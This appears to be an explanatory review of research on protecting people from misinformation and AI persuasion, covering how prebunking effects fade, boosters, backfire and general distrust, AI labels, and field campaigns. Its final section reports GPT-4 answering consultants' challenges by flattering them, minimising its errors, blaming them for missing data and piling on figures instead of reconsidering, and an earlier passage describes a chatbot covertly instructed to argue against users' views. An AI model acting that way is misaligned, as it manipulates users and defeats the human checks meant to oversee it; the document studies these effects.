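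### Text, game and video after a month

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans. One tested a text, one tested the *Bad News* game, and three tested a short video. Because the team had earlier found that repeated testing helps preserve an inoculation's effect, they tested each treated person only once afterward in the text experiment, the game experiment and the first video experiment.

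The text combined a message about the scientific consensus on climate change with an inoculation against claims that scientists disagree. Participants read a misleading petition immediately, 8 days or 29 days later, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists think that humans are changing the climate (the correct answer is 97%). The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had not read the text, while the average rose from 85% to 92% among people who had just read it.

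Players of the game rated how reliable misleading posts were. The video, which lasted 30 seconds in the final experiment, explained how emotional language can mislead, and viewers then tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The table gives each treatment's effect as Cohen's d:

| Treatment | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
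| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video (final experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 |

The outcomes differ, so the share of the effect that remained is more informative than its size. After 8 days, 52% of the text's effect remained, and after 29 days, 38% did. The loss must have slowed, because at the rate of the first 8 days only about 9% would have remained after 29.

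The game kept about 31% of its initial effect after 9 days. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effects of games fade faster than those of texts, but the evidence for this is weak. The game experiment had only about 135 people per group, and its 9-day result is consistent with anything from no effect to a d of 0.50. The text was also tested more easily, on the same single issue it had taught people about. The researchers cite an earlier study in which a text's effect faded faster than a game's when both taught techniques.

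The video's effect seems to have lasted best, with 78% of it remaining, but everyone in that experiment had also taken a test straight after watching. The first video experiment didn't include that test, and its effect was no longer significant after two weeks. The 78% is therefore probably too high for people who watch a video without answering questions about it. It also compares the 5,703 people who took the first test with the 2,220 who completed the whole study.

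### Whether a delay can help

McGuire thought people need time to build up their defences, in which case protection could grow at first. But Maertens and colleagues found that it faded fastest in the early days. They report that Banas and Rains's meta-analysis of older inoculation experiments found limited evidence that a delay helps, and signs that protection declines from about two weeks.

These results don't fully refute McGuire, because his evidence for a delay concerned new arguments, whereas the climate text had prepared people for the claim the petition made. Chatbots will often use new arguments, so it would be useful to know whether protection against them rises for a few days before it falls.

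The older research on forewarning cannot help here, because its warnings came only minutes before the message.

### Forgetting or losing motivation

Protection may fade because people forget what they learned or lose the motivation to defend themselves. Maertens and colleagues measured memory with a 12-question test of the treatment's content. They measured motivation by asking people, for example, how strongly they agreed that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it.

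Memory predicted resistance better than motivation did for all three formats. In the game experiment, motivation had no reliable direct link to how people rated misleading posts, although more motivated people remembered more. Repeating the text or playing a second game improved memory without raising motivation. The effects faded much as memories do, quickly at first and then more slowly.

This evidence favours forgetting as the main cause, but it has weaknesses. Attentive people may both remember a lesson better and judge posts better, without the better memory causing the better judgement. In the climate experiment, remembering the text and estimating the consensus correctly were almost the same task. The researchers also made a video to raise motivation, but motivation rose by only 0.02 standard deviations, so the experiment could not show what a larger increase would do.

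### Which boosters worked

A booster is a short reminder or repeat of a training. Maertens and colleagues gave boosters eight or nine days after the first training and measured resistance about 20 days later. They did not compare different timings, so the best time for a booster is unknown.

In the final video experiment, people who had seen the original video were randomly assigned a second one:

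| Second video | Effect after 29 days (d) | Gain in memory over an unrelated video (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | – |
| Warning about manipulation, no explanation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Explanation of the technique, no warning | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Only the explanation clearly improved resistance. By a rough calculation, its advantage over the unrelated video is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the original video improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, but barely improved resistance. Resistance must therefore depend on more than remembering the lesson, unless the memory test, which was not very reliable, failed to measure what people had learned from the explanation.

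The other boosters have weaker support. Reading the climate text twice had an effect of 0.48 after 29 days, compared with 0.28 for one reading, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A five-minute version of the game improved memory but had no significant effect on ratings after 29 days, though Maertens and colleagues list it among the effective boosters.

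The cheapest measure for a company that trains staff to resist AI persuasion would be a quiz right after the lesson. Comparing the video experiments suggests that a quiz helps, although the experiments also differed in other ways. A reminder about a week later of how the tactics work seems more worthwhile than another warning that AI is dangerous.

### Prebunking around the 2024 election

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested an inoculation on 5,432 registered US voters during an election campaign, between 24 October and 4 November 2024. Some received refutations of rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, and others received neutral material about voting. GPT-4o wrote the material. About nine in ten participants discussed it with a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. Everyone then read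 two published articles that spread the rumours.

The researchers questioned 4,385 of these voters again between 11 and 15 November, after the election. All answers were on scales from 0 to 10:

| Effect of prebunking | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours it covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national election | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

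About 63% of the prebunking's effect on the rumours it covered remained, though the later effect could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35 points. The effect on the other topic barely declined, which suggests that prebunking can make people more broadly sceptical of election rumours for at least a week or two.

The gain in confidence may have faded partly because of the election itself. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the count rose by about one point relative to the earlier survey in the researchers' model, about six times the original effect of the prebunking.

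Articles and chatbots reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts, but only 501 people in the second survey had been assigned an article, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The second survey also did not present the rumours again in new articles, so it shows that people's beliefs stayed lower but does not test whether they could resist a fresh attempt to persuade them.

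### How long AI persuasion lasts

An AI's persuasive effect also shrinks after the conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. In a commentary on the experiment, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report an immediate shift of 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later.

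The one-third figure comes from comparing each person's immediate change with the change that remained more than a month later. For every point that people had moved at first, 0.34 points remained on average. When Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original view, the figure fell to 0.25.

Both calculations include changes that the chatbot did not cause, such as people reconsidering the candidates on their own. A direct comparison of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups avoids this problem, and it showed a remaining effect of 26%, which was not statistically significant. The follow-up had too few people to measure such a small effect well, so "about a third" is a reasonable but uncertain estimate.

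Other experiments give clearer evidence that some of the effect lasts:

| AI persuasion | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| GPT-4o on UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Several AI models on UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The first row comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either positively or even-handedly. The second comes from the levers experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The third comes from the contest with human experts. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from that contest again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In the charity experiment,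 neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

After a month, GPT-4o's persuasion had faded about as much as the protection the climate text gave. But an advocate can choose to speak to people just before they vote or buy something, and a trainer usually doesn't know when that conversation will take place. Protection during the conversation matters most when people act straight away, because much of the AI's influence will have faded before a decision made several months later.

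### A lesson that fades before people need it

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a chatbot moves untrained people by 12 points, and a lesson cuts this to 6 if the conversation follows immediately. The lesson's protective effect is then 6 points. It might halve every 10 days, or 2 of the 6 points might last permanently while the other 4 halve every 10 days:

| Days since the lesson | Chatbot's effect if all protection fades | Chatbot's effect if 2 points last |
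|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 9.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 30 | 11.3 points | 9.5 points |
| 60 | 11.9 points | 9.9 points |

After two months, the lesson has either almost no effect or about a third of its original effect. The two cases differ by only a point after 10 days, so they would be hard to distinguish in a short follow-up. The climate text's effect was closer to the second case, at least for the first month.

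If all the protection fades, people would have to repeat the lesson every 10 days, or about 36 times a year, to always keep at least half of it. This assumes that each repeat restores the protection but doesn't slow later forgetting. A good booster might also slow forgetting, in which case people would need it less often.

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a long time can pass before the next encounter. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some users, it had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. In the first five weeks, the subject came up with only a third of these users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but after eight weeks the figure was only 60%.

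Those eight weeks of occasional persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. A user who took a lesson at the start would probably have forgotten much of it by the time the subject came up, though there was also little persuasion to resist.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

A notice above every chat avoids the problem of forgetting, but people may pay less attention to it the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Anderson and colleagues (2016) used brain scans and mouse movements to study how attention to computer security warnings declines with repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better than ones that always looked the same.

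Someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day would see its opening notice 3,650 times a year. The experiments on AI labels and warnings mostly showed people a notice in a single session, when it was still new, so their results may overestimate how many regular users would read it.

Habituation does not always remove protection, because a user who stops reading a notice may still remember it. The greater danger is that the user will miss a change in the message. For example, someone who has learned to ignore a daily "You are talking to an AI" notice may miss a new line in the same box disclosing that the chatbot has instructions to argue for a tax cut. Showing an intent disclosure only when a chatbot has such instructions, and making it look different from the routine notice, should reduce this risk.

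### The missing follow-ups of AI protections

No study of an AI warning, literacy lesson or tactic alert appears to have retested participants days or weeks later. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* measured final attitudes after the chat, in the same session as the warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, participants talked to the persuasive chatbot in the same session as the LLMimic tutorial. Users of a live alert such as DISARM don't have to remember a lesson, but it is also unknown whether they resist persuasion better once the alerts stop.

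To measure how fast a lesson's effect fades, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot immediately, after 10 days or after 30 days, with an untrained group at each point. Each person should have only one conversation, since an earlier one could act as a booster. Suppose the lesson's protective effect starts at 6.8 points, the same as the effect of the intent disclosure in the British study after adjusting for starting attitudes, and half of it remains after a month. Detecting the remaining 3.4 points would take slightly more than 500 people per group. If about half dropped out, as they did over a month in the climate experiment, researchers would need to recruit over 1,000 per group.

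A follow-up without a second conversation would also show whether warned people remain less persuaded. In the British experiment, the unadjusted shifts were 12.6 points without a notice and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. If 40% of each shift remained after a month, they would be 5.0 and 2.5 points. The gap between them could close faster if people remember the chatbot's arguments but forget the warning, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. It could also close if warned people had only hidden their change of mind to avoid looking gullible. A lasting gap would be evidence that the disclosure had affected what people really thought.

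## Tests for backfire and general distrust

A protection can wear off, but it can also do harm while it lasts. Researchers use the word "backfire" for four different harms:

- The AI persuades protected people more than unprotected ones.
- People start to distrust accurate content as well as misleading content.
- People feel protected when they are not.
- People turn against whoever made the disclosure.

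A study can rule out one of these effects and miss the others. For example, an experiment that measures only opinions on a tax would not show whether its warning also made people distrust accurate medical advice.

### Belief that moves towards the advocate

No label or warning in the AI experiments described so far reliably made an AI advocate more persuasive. The American and British tests of identity labels both make an increase of more than about 2 points unlikely. Forewarned people sometimes shift towards a speaker's position before hearing the message, but the warning still protects them once they hear it.

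Work on conspiracy theories gives more reason for concern. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples with 27,996 people, found a small average benefit (0.16 standard deviations) that varied widely. In PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, the researcher Stasielowicz says that some interventions "even seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking". With an average this close to zero, a few interventions would appear to do so by chance, so this is weak evidence that any really backfired. Interventions that checked specific claims tended to do better than general appeals to be sceptical.

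### Suspicion that looks like detection

If people spot more manipulative AI messages after taking a course on them, they may have learned to tell manipulative messages from sound ones, or they may just call more messages manipulative. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. A hit means calling a manipulative message manipulative, and a false alarm means calling a sound one manipulative.

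This invented example compares two courses:

| | Hits | False alarms | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 0.8 |
| After a course that only adds suspicion | 50% | 21% | 29 points | 0.8 |
| After a course that improves discernment | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 1.6 |

The two courses would score equally well on a test that contained only manipulative messages. The last column, d′, shows how they differ by measuring discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of message apart. To calculate it, researchers convert each percentage into a position on a normal curve, written z, and subtract: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms). Before training, d′ is −0.84 − (−1.64), or 0.8. It is the same for the suspicious group because the only change is that its members need less evidence before they say "manipulative".

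The gap between hits and false alarms nearly doubles in that group even though its discrimination has not changed. For a similar reason, Higham objects to the common practice of subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true items.

The harm from extra suspicion depends on how common manipulation is. If 100 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, the suspicious group catches 30 more of them than before, but also wrongly rejects 144 more sound ones. With news, people already tend to err toward disbelief. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) collected 303 results from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of them, but in 203 they made slightly more mistakes about true news than about false news.

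A lesson about AI can have the same problem. In Puppart and Aru's experiment with maths puzzles, students who had read about ChatGPT's failings rejected more of its wrong solutions but also more of its correct ones. Their d′ was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for the other students. With 36 students, these figures are very rough, but they show no sign that the lesson improved discernment.

### The reanalysis of inoculation games

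Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection to five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. Players had rated true and false news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. One of the five papers had left the ratings of true items out of its main analysis, and another had not reported them.

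To use the whole scale, the researchers treated each point as a possible cut-off between "true" and "fake". They plotted the rates of correct and mistaken "true" answers at every cut-off and measured the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that someone rates a random true item above a random false one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. A separate score for response bias runs from −1 (everything rated true) to 1 (everything rated fake).

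| Activity | People | Discrimination (AUC), before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 online survey | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Control group, same experiment | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 experiment | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Tetris, same experiment | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

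Both games made people much more likely to call news fake. Their ability to tell real news from fake improved only slightly, and the control groups improved almost as much. The control groups played a game about falling blocks, which cannot teach anyone to recognise misinformation, so the improvement probably came from practice or from the particular news items.

The large survey had no control group, and its true items were a poor test of general distrust. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game* that these items were about widely reported events, which players rated near the top of the scale before playing. Extra suspicion was unlikely to change players' minds about stories they already knew were true, so mainly the false items lost credibility.

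Still, the title of the 2023 paper is a little stronger than its smaller experiments support. By a rough calculation, the result for the 96 *Bad News* players is consistent with anything from a slight loss of discrimination to a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. The same players' response bias shifted by 0.47 standard deviations, so the evidence for added suspicion is much stronger than the evidence about discrimination.

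Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students each repeated the 2020 experiment with more true tweets. In all four versions, the game reduced belief in true tweets as much or almost as much as it reduced belief in false ones.

An Indian experiment with 1,002 people found that a game clearly improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones (d = 0.45). But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and response bias did not change reliably. Each test had only two true headlines, and the sample was too small to detect a very slight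 gain, but the study should have detected an effect as large as the original.

### Replies from inoculation researchers

Inoculation researchers have responded by changing the games and pooling more data. In 2024, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises to the games (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of one of the Leder team's experiments, with 2,558 people. After *Bad News* alone, players were more inclined to call news fake (d = 0.35) and no better at telling true news from fake (d = −0.05, not significant). With the exercises, the shift towards "fake" was 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06. The feedback seems to have prevented about half of the added suspicion, but people improved very little at telling true from false.

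The pooled analyses contradict each other. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to judge information false but no better at discriminating. Financial incentives did improve discrimination without adding suspicion, which suggests that people could often judge better if they made more effort.

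An earlier meta-analysis also found that inoculation improves discernment, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) criticised its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

Stafford finds the 33-experiment analysis impressive but notes that all its data come from one extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them will not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, which found that participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

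The choice of headlines can change whether a test finds general distrust. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) reported that the game *Bad News* reduced belief in false headlines and had no overall effect on belief in real ones. But players who saw one set of headlines first trusted real news less after the game, while those who saw the other set first trusted it more. The researchers warned that the headlines might have skewed the findings.

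The analyses may also disagree because the experiments test different skills. A viewer who has just learned about emotional manipulation should spot emotionally manipulative posts well. Judging whether a headline is true is harder, because true stories can be emotional too. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest this as one reason why *Bad News* fails. They note that the game teaches players to see polarised coverage as a sign of misinformation, though reputable newspapers also publish it, and that players get little practice in recognising true news.

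*Bad News* without feedback probably makes people more suspicious, and any gain in discernment is small. The evidence on short videos is less conclusive. General distrust is harder to avoid in lessons on AI advocacy, because chatbots persuade people on policy mainly by supplying many facts, and honest answers also contain facts. Someone who learns to treat statistics as a warning sign will therefore distrust honest answers too.

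### Feeling protected

The 2020 *Bad News* experiment also shows how training can increase confidence without improving judgement. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported that the game made players more confident in their own assessments, but only if they changed their ratings in the right direction. All 18 headlines in the reported test were fake, so lowering a rating always counted as correct, even for players who had become more suspicious of all news. In the reanalysis of the same experiment, players did not reliably get better at telling real news from fake.

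LLMimic players likewise rated their AI literacy higher after the tutorial, although people with higher scores were no better at resisting the persuaders. None of these experiments measured how the extra confidence affected people's behavior. That confidence would be harmful if it led them to consult chatbots about more important decisions or to check fewer answers. A follow-up could record how often trained people check a chatbot's claims.

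### An AI label that blurred true and false

Lin and Zhang report the most surprising backfire result in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*. They had 433 people in China rate the credibility of eight social media posts about food and health on a five-point scale. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

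The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones. The paper gives a coefficient of −0.922 for the false posts. If this is the interaction term, as seems likely, the label made false posts about 0.71 points more credible and shrank the gap between accurate and false posts by 0.92 points. The interaction was statistically significant (F = 213.91, p < .001).

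Lin and Zhang suggest that the label makes people see a machine as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold and poor at explaining things, which hurts accurate claims. They think favourable attitudes to AI in China may have contributed. Participants with more negative attitudes penalised accurate posts more when they saw the label. Among these participants, the label also did less to help false posts about food, but this was not the case for posts about disease.

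A simpler possible explanation is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pilot test and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, and the label moved the scores of both kinds towards the middle. Under either explanation, people became worse at telling true posts from false ones, which is a different problem from general distrust.

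The result needs a replication before regulators rely on it. Lin and Zhang say they know of no earlier study with this pattern, and most of the research they review found that AI labels lower people's ratings of scientific content. Their experiment, run in the spring of 2024, used only four posts of each kind and measured credibility, not changes in belief. In their American experiment on policy messages, Gallegos and colleagues found that a label did not change how accurate people thought a message was.

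### Who pays for a disclosure

In the British chatbot experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no such effect for the identity label. Their equivalence tests ruled out changes of more than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale of perceived manipulation and more than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the chatbot.

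The harsher judgement may have been fair, since the notice revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. But it also gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their intent, because those that do persuade fewer people and look more manipulative. Campaigns can avoid both effects by concealing their intent, unless someone finds out, so voluntary disclosure would put honest campaigns at a disadvantage.

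An AI label can also reduce sales even when the labelled content is balanced. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, discusses *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a paper by Choi and colleagues. The paper reports a long randomised trial on a large car-selling platform in Asia, which showed shoppers AI-written summaries of reviews. When the platform labelled a balanced summary as AI-generated, shoppers engaged more at first but later bought less than shoppers who saw the same summary without a label. "Backfire" here means lost sales, and the result does not show whether the shoppers made worse decisions. Holtz also questions how general the result is, because the trial compared many versions of the summaries and the pattern may hold for only a couple.

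### Trust and generosity after AI warnings

A warning about one chatbot could make people distrust AI in general. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* measured trust in generative AI before and after the conversation. The warnings reduced trust by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise).

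This makes a large loss of trust unlikely, but it does not show that the warnings were selective. The pooled reduction in persuasion was only 2.06 points, and a loss of trust that small remains possible. People can also keep their general trust in AI and still dismiss a sound argument in the conversation they were warned about. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they have not tested this, and call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

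LLMimic offers some evidence on whether training causes general distrust, because one of its chatbots asked for donations to a charity and another asked for money without stating a cause. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic players pledged more to the charity than video watchers did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the other chatbot ($43.18 against $60.82). *Train Yourself as an LLM* interprets this as a sign that players responded to the ethics of each request instead of cutting all spending.

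However, comparing only the people who paid can mislead. If the tutorial put off half-hearted donors, the average gift from the rest would rise even if nobody became more generous. The share of people who paid is a better guide, and it fell by about the same amount for the charity (6.7 percentage points) as for the chatbot with no cause (6.2). Counting a gift to the charity as a hit and a payment to the other chatbot as a false alarm gives a d′ of 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after LLMimic. By these measures, the tutorial made people slightly less willing to pay anyone and did not improve their discernment. The groups were small and the money was imaginary, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

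### Warnings about an AI that is right

A warning that weakens AI persuasion would do harm when that persuasion is useful, most clearly when it corrects false beliefs. Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested something close to such a warning. Conversations with AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people learned that the AI's goal was to persuade them, when the researchers framed the exchange as a debate, or when they halved the length of the AI's replies. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments.

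This is encouraging, because disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its influence on British policy opinions. People may find it easier to discount an advocate's selection of facts on a disputed policy than to dismiss specific evidence against a conspiracy theory. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and the British disclosure was unusually detailed.

Warnings of bias appear to do more damage to useful persuasion. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party, its corrections of economic misconceptions were about a quarter less effective. The damage seems to depend on whether a warning describes the AI as having a goal or as being an opponent, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

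*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduce belief in the misinformation they cover but leave people no better at judging new claims alone, so losing this kind of help could matter.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. When the researchers then instructed the model to stick to the truth, its arguments for a conspiracy raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while its arguments against still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Some of the reduction came from the model refusing to argue for the theory, which it did 14.8% of the time. When it did comply, it could still mislead people by arranging true facts suggestively.

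The instruction therefore reduced harmful persuasion much more than useful persuasion. No study has yet shown that a warning can do this. Adding a warning to the same experiment would test whether it can.

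## Field studies of prebunking campaigns and of users challenging a chatbot

Paid participants have a reason to read a warning or finish a lesson, but a public campaign has to hold the attention of people who opened an app for something else. Two large advertising campaigns have tried to do this with prebunking videos, though neither was about AI. The best-known study of people arguing with a chatbot over its advice did not test any way to protect them.

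### Prebunking advertisements on YouTube and Instagram

In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short prebunking videos as YouTube ads aimed at people who follow US political news. The videos had already done well in laboratory tests. Within 24 hours, the researchers quizzed viewers and a control group on the manipulation technique the video had explained. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than the control group. Google has since shown these and other prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

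Van der Linden and colleagues ran a campaign on Instagram, where people scroll quickly and pay less attention. In February 2025, their 19-second video reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It warned of emotional manipulation and gave a mild example, an invented headline that linked yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, the researchers polled users with a single question, which had two possible answers, about the manipulation used in an invented headline. They repeated the poll after five months.

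| | Watched at least half the video | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the first poll | 403 | 403 |
| Response rate | 0.85% | 0.34% |
| Correct after 1–10 days | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Answers to the second poll | 244 | 432 |
| Correct after 5 months | 66.4% | 44.0% |

The gap was 21.4 percentage points in the first poll (95% confidence interval 14.6 to 28.0) and about 22 in the second. Few users clicked a link to learn more about prebunking, but those who had watched the video did so more often (0.31%, compared with 0.11% of the comparison group).

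### Who the Instagram study compared

Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers grouped them by birth month. Users born in April, July or October were the comparison group and did not get the video. Birth month should have little to do with the ability to spot manipulation, so comparing everyone born in those months with everyone else would have been almost as good as a randomized experiment.

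The researchers polled only the 45,285 people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those it had reached, and compared them with a group that included people who would have scrolled straight past it. People willing to watch a video about manipulation may already be better than average at recognising it. The viewers were also 2.5 times as likely to answer the poll, which suggests that the groups differed.

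Even if the video caused the whole 21-point gap, the average gain among everyone it reached would be only about 2.6 points, assuming it did nothing for the 88% who watched less than half of it. But at the reported price of $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign would have cost only about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched at least half.

The result after five months looks surprising given how quickly the effect faded in the laboratory follow-ups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember. They also acknowledge that more motivated people may have answered the second poll, and that they cannot tell whether the same people answered both. Selection could also explain the result. If viewers were already better at spotting manipulation before they saw the video, there would be no reason to expect that advantage to fade.

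### Recognition is not resistance

The poll measured recognition of one technique in one headline. Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers, so the viewers did only about 10 points better than chance. The comparison group did worse than chance, which suggests that something about the question misled people. The poll also had no neutral headline, so it could not distinguish better recognition from general suspicion.

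Neither poll shows whether the videos made anyone harder to persuade. The Instagram researchers call identifying manipulation only a first step towards resisting it, and they had no data on whether viewers argued against manipulative content or found it less credible. Google's Jigsaw unit paid for the study, and three of the five authors work for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign.

The video is also limited by its subject, because even a viewer who remembered a lesson on fearmongering might have no use for it against a chatbot that argues with facts. A campaign about chatbots would also be harder to evaluate, because advertisers can show people a quiz in their feeds but cannot observe their private conversations with a chatbot.

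### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Many companies rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Walsh quotes Harvard researcher Steven Randazzo on pharmaceutical executives who thought this removed the risk. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues, examines what happens during the check.

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. This kind of work was familiar to them, although no client's money depended on the answer. They had financial data and interview notes, according to State of AI, a consultant's website that summarises the research. They challenged GPT-4 by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies and proposing alternatives.

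GPT-4 first responded with more statistics in support of its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges it drew on a wider range of appeals, which the researchers sorted into Aristotle's three kinds:

- **Credibility.** GPT-4 admitted errors but presented them as minor, or shifted the blame, for instance by telling a consultant that they had not provided any financial data.
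- **Logic.** It offered comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the conclusion it had already reached.
- **Emotion.** It repeated the consultant's own wording, praised their judgement and wrote of what "we" had found.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

### How many consultants took part

Published accounts of the study disagree about its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* also reports 244, who made 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's answers. The consultants came from a larger experiment with more than 750 participants, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank.

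These numbers are consistent if 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the clothing case and 72 of them challenged it, on average a little under twice each. The 4,339 prompts seem more likely to have come from all 244, which would be about 18 each for a single task. Walsh attributes them all to the 72, which would be about 60 each.

If this reading is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4. For a company that depends on human checking, staff who do not check may then be a bigger risk than staff who challenge the model and are persuaded by its reply.

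### What the consultant study measured

The study documents GPT-4's rhetorical defence of its answers but provides much less evidence of whether that defence persuaded the consultants. They all used the same GPT-4, so there was no comparison group that got neutral replies. The consultants also chose whether to challenge it, and those who did may have been more sceptical or may have received worse answers. *Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of an article by the researchers, says only that the flood of unrequested data "could" lead users to override their expert judgement.

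Skills4Good AI writes that GPT-4 responded to all 132 challenges by escalating and never by correcting itself. This uniform result depends on what counts as escalation. Many of the consultants' challenges asked for clarification or justification, so a reply that defended the answer with more supporting data may have been what the consultant asked for.

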